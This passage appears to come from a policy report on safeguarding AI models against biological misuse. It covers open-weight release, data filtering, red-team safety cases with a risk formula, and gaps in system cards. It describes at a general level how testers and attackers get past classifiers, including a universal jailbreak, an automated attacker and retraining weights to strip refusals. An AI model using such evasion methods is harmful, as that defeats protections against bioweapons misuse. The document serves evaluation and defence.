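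The developer has to test vetting with exercises rather than thousands of automated prompts. It could submit a few staged applications, including one from a front company with plausible paperwork. With a laboratory's agreement, it could also use one of the laboratory's access keys from an unfamiliar place and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

### An open-weight language model

For an open-weight model, the relevant adversary is the most capable person willing to remove the safeguards and share the result. Training-data filtering is the main barrier because it is the hardest to undo.

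Refusal training and unlearning are weak second barriers because further training defeats them too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. A second barrier that fails for different reasons has to come from outside the weights. The developer could publish a less capable model and host the stronger one behind classifiers, or release the model in stages and stop if vetted testers find something serious.

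Filtering hinders a well-equipped virology laboratory less in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because the laboratory can train its own copy on the missing literature, just as an attacker can. A biologist without the skill or hardware to do this gets a worse model.

Testers have to try modifying the model's weights as well as using adversarial prompts. Tse and colleagues recommend giving testers full access so that they can retrain, edit, compress and merge the model, as people will after release. Testers should also try many training settings and give the model hazardous documents. Even after such tests, Tse and colleagues recommend reporting wider uncertainty about the remaining risk than for a hosted model.

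Retesting a model is less useful after its weights are published because the developer can't recall them. The developer can still examine the altered versions people upload and use what it learns to decide whether to publish the next model.

### An open biological design model

A model that designs proteins or genomes can't refuse a request, but a developer that hosts it can screen its outputs, monitor its users and withdraw access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that all these controls become unenforceable once the weights are public.

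The remaining option is to withhold training data. Leaving out public viral sequences is a weak barrier because an attacker can cheaply retrain the model on them. The barrier should be stronger when the missing data are new experimental results that stay under access controls, like those in the upper tiers of Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme. The developer should therefore retrain its own model on whatever public data an attacker could find, and judge the retrained version. If that version is acceptable, open release is reasonable. Otherwise, the developer should host the model, since a second barrier inside the weights is unlikely to help.

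Hosted tools can have different access rules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) pairs its risk levels with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and guidance on verifying them. Managed access also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use their tools. Running such a service takes academic laboratories time and money, which is a good reason to reserve it for the few models that fail the retraining test.

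Operating a design model once took specialist skill, but a general-purpose AI agent may now be able to do it for an adversary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when researchers test them separately. The developer should therefore test the design model with a capable agent operating it. The results may not hold the next year, because a better agent can make the design model more dangerous without any change to its weights.

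### Safety cases

A regulator or a customer can't repeat most of a developer's tests, so they need what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It should be laid out so that they can find its weakest step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help, and in a control case, that safeguards keep attackers from getting it. A developer that can no longer rule out dangerous abilities needs a control case.

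*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, not only the share of attacks they block. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get useful answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from an unguarded model). The developer records how the total score grows with the time each tester spends.

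It then enters that time into a model of risk:

Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to reach the same chance of success. The risk the assistant adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

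As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who completes the project has a 1% chance of success.

| Situation | Time to complete the project | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 days | 2% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 days | 40% | 0.040 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 days | 15% | 0.015 |

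The assistant adds 0.038 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.013 with them, so the safeguards remove about two thirds of the added risk, even though a determined attacker can still get every answer. The result depends heavily on expert estimates of how long people persist. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. Testers who were repeatedly banned would spend their time replacing accounts, so Clymer and colleagues let them continue and add a time penalty for each ban. A different team measures that penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing everything at once is often impractical. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates from separate tests were too optimistic, so anyone judging the results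 should ask which parts the developer tested together and how it combined the rest.

In the example, the red team keeps working after release, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the agreed threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, because novices need time to complete a project. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and it would be far too long for harms that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave those harms as an open problem.

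The example assumes that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. That assumption does not fit the newest models, so a case for one like Mythos 5 would need a separate argument about states and theft. UK AISI's principles do not cover security against theft either. The example also uses identity checks to stop banned users from returning, not to lift the classifier for approved users. A developer with a verified-access programme therefore has to show separately that it rarely approves users by mistake and that it would detect the resulting misuse.

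### What an outside judge should request

Based on UK AISI's process, a basic set of documents would cover the requirements, a list of safeguards, the evidence that they work, a schedule for reassessment, and a justification that connects these. The list of safeguards should include access checks and the measures that keep safeguards effective over time. UK AISI also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence, and that developers consider publishing a redacted version of the justification.

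GovAI's recommendations would make the evidence easier to compare. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. BioTIER could be one of these benchmarks. Developers would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was afterwards. Its capability matters because some ways of disguising a harmful request also make the answers worse. Developers would also explain how they will strengthen the safeguards as models become more helpful to attackers, even within one capability tier.

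Anyone judging the results of test attacks on the system should ask who the testers were, what they earned for success, how long they had and which version they attacked. Failure by poorly motivated testers is weak evidence that the system can withstand attack. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the average novice attacker, have at least the same resources and gain nothing if the system passes.

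### What system cards leave out

Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, which makes comparison difficult. Evidence about safeguards is less complete. GovAI finds that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole system, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

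Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has good evidence on some points and incomplete evidence on others. Its results for the cybersecurity classifiers are useful for judging them. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. An outside firm got one difficult task past similar safeguards, using a method that took five days to adapt to the launch version.

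Anthropic also explains why these tests might overstate the protection. Participants in its bounty programme could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Most attacked Opus 4.8 running similar safeguards rather than Fable.

The card has no comparable section on attacks against the new biology classifiers. It describes the unguarded model's biological abilities at length and lists the protections, but a reader can't tell how much effort it takes to get past them. Anthropic discusses its protections further in separate risk reports, and publishing some details could help attackers. A judge could ask to see those details in confidence.

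Over-refusal figures are also easy to misread. On a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the developer interface and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. Neither figure reflects what biologists experienced that month, perhaps because the set contained little biology or because answers from the fallback model did not count as refusals. Anyone judging a system should ask for separate refusal and fallback rates, broken down by scientific field.

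Anthropic describes its safety results for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June, and it replaced the biology classifier two months later. Anyone evaluating the safeguards therefore needs the date and configuration of every result, and new results after an update.

Governments do not yet have a settled way to request this evidence. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how US officials raised concerns about Fable's safeguards through informal channels after its release. GovAI has outlined composite "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker, but the framework is still preliminary.
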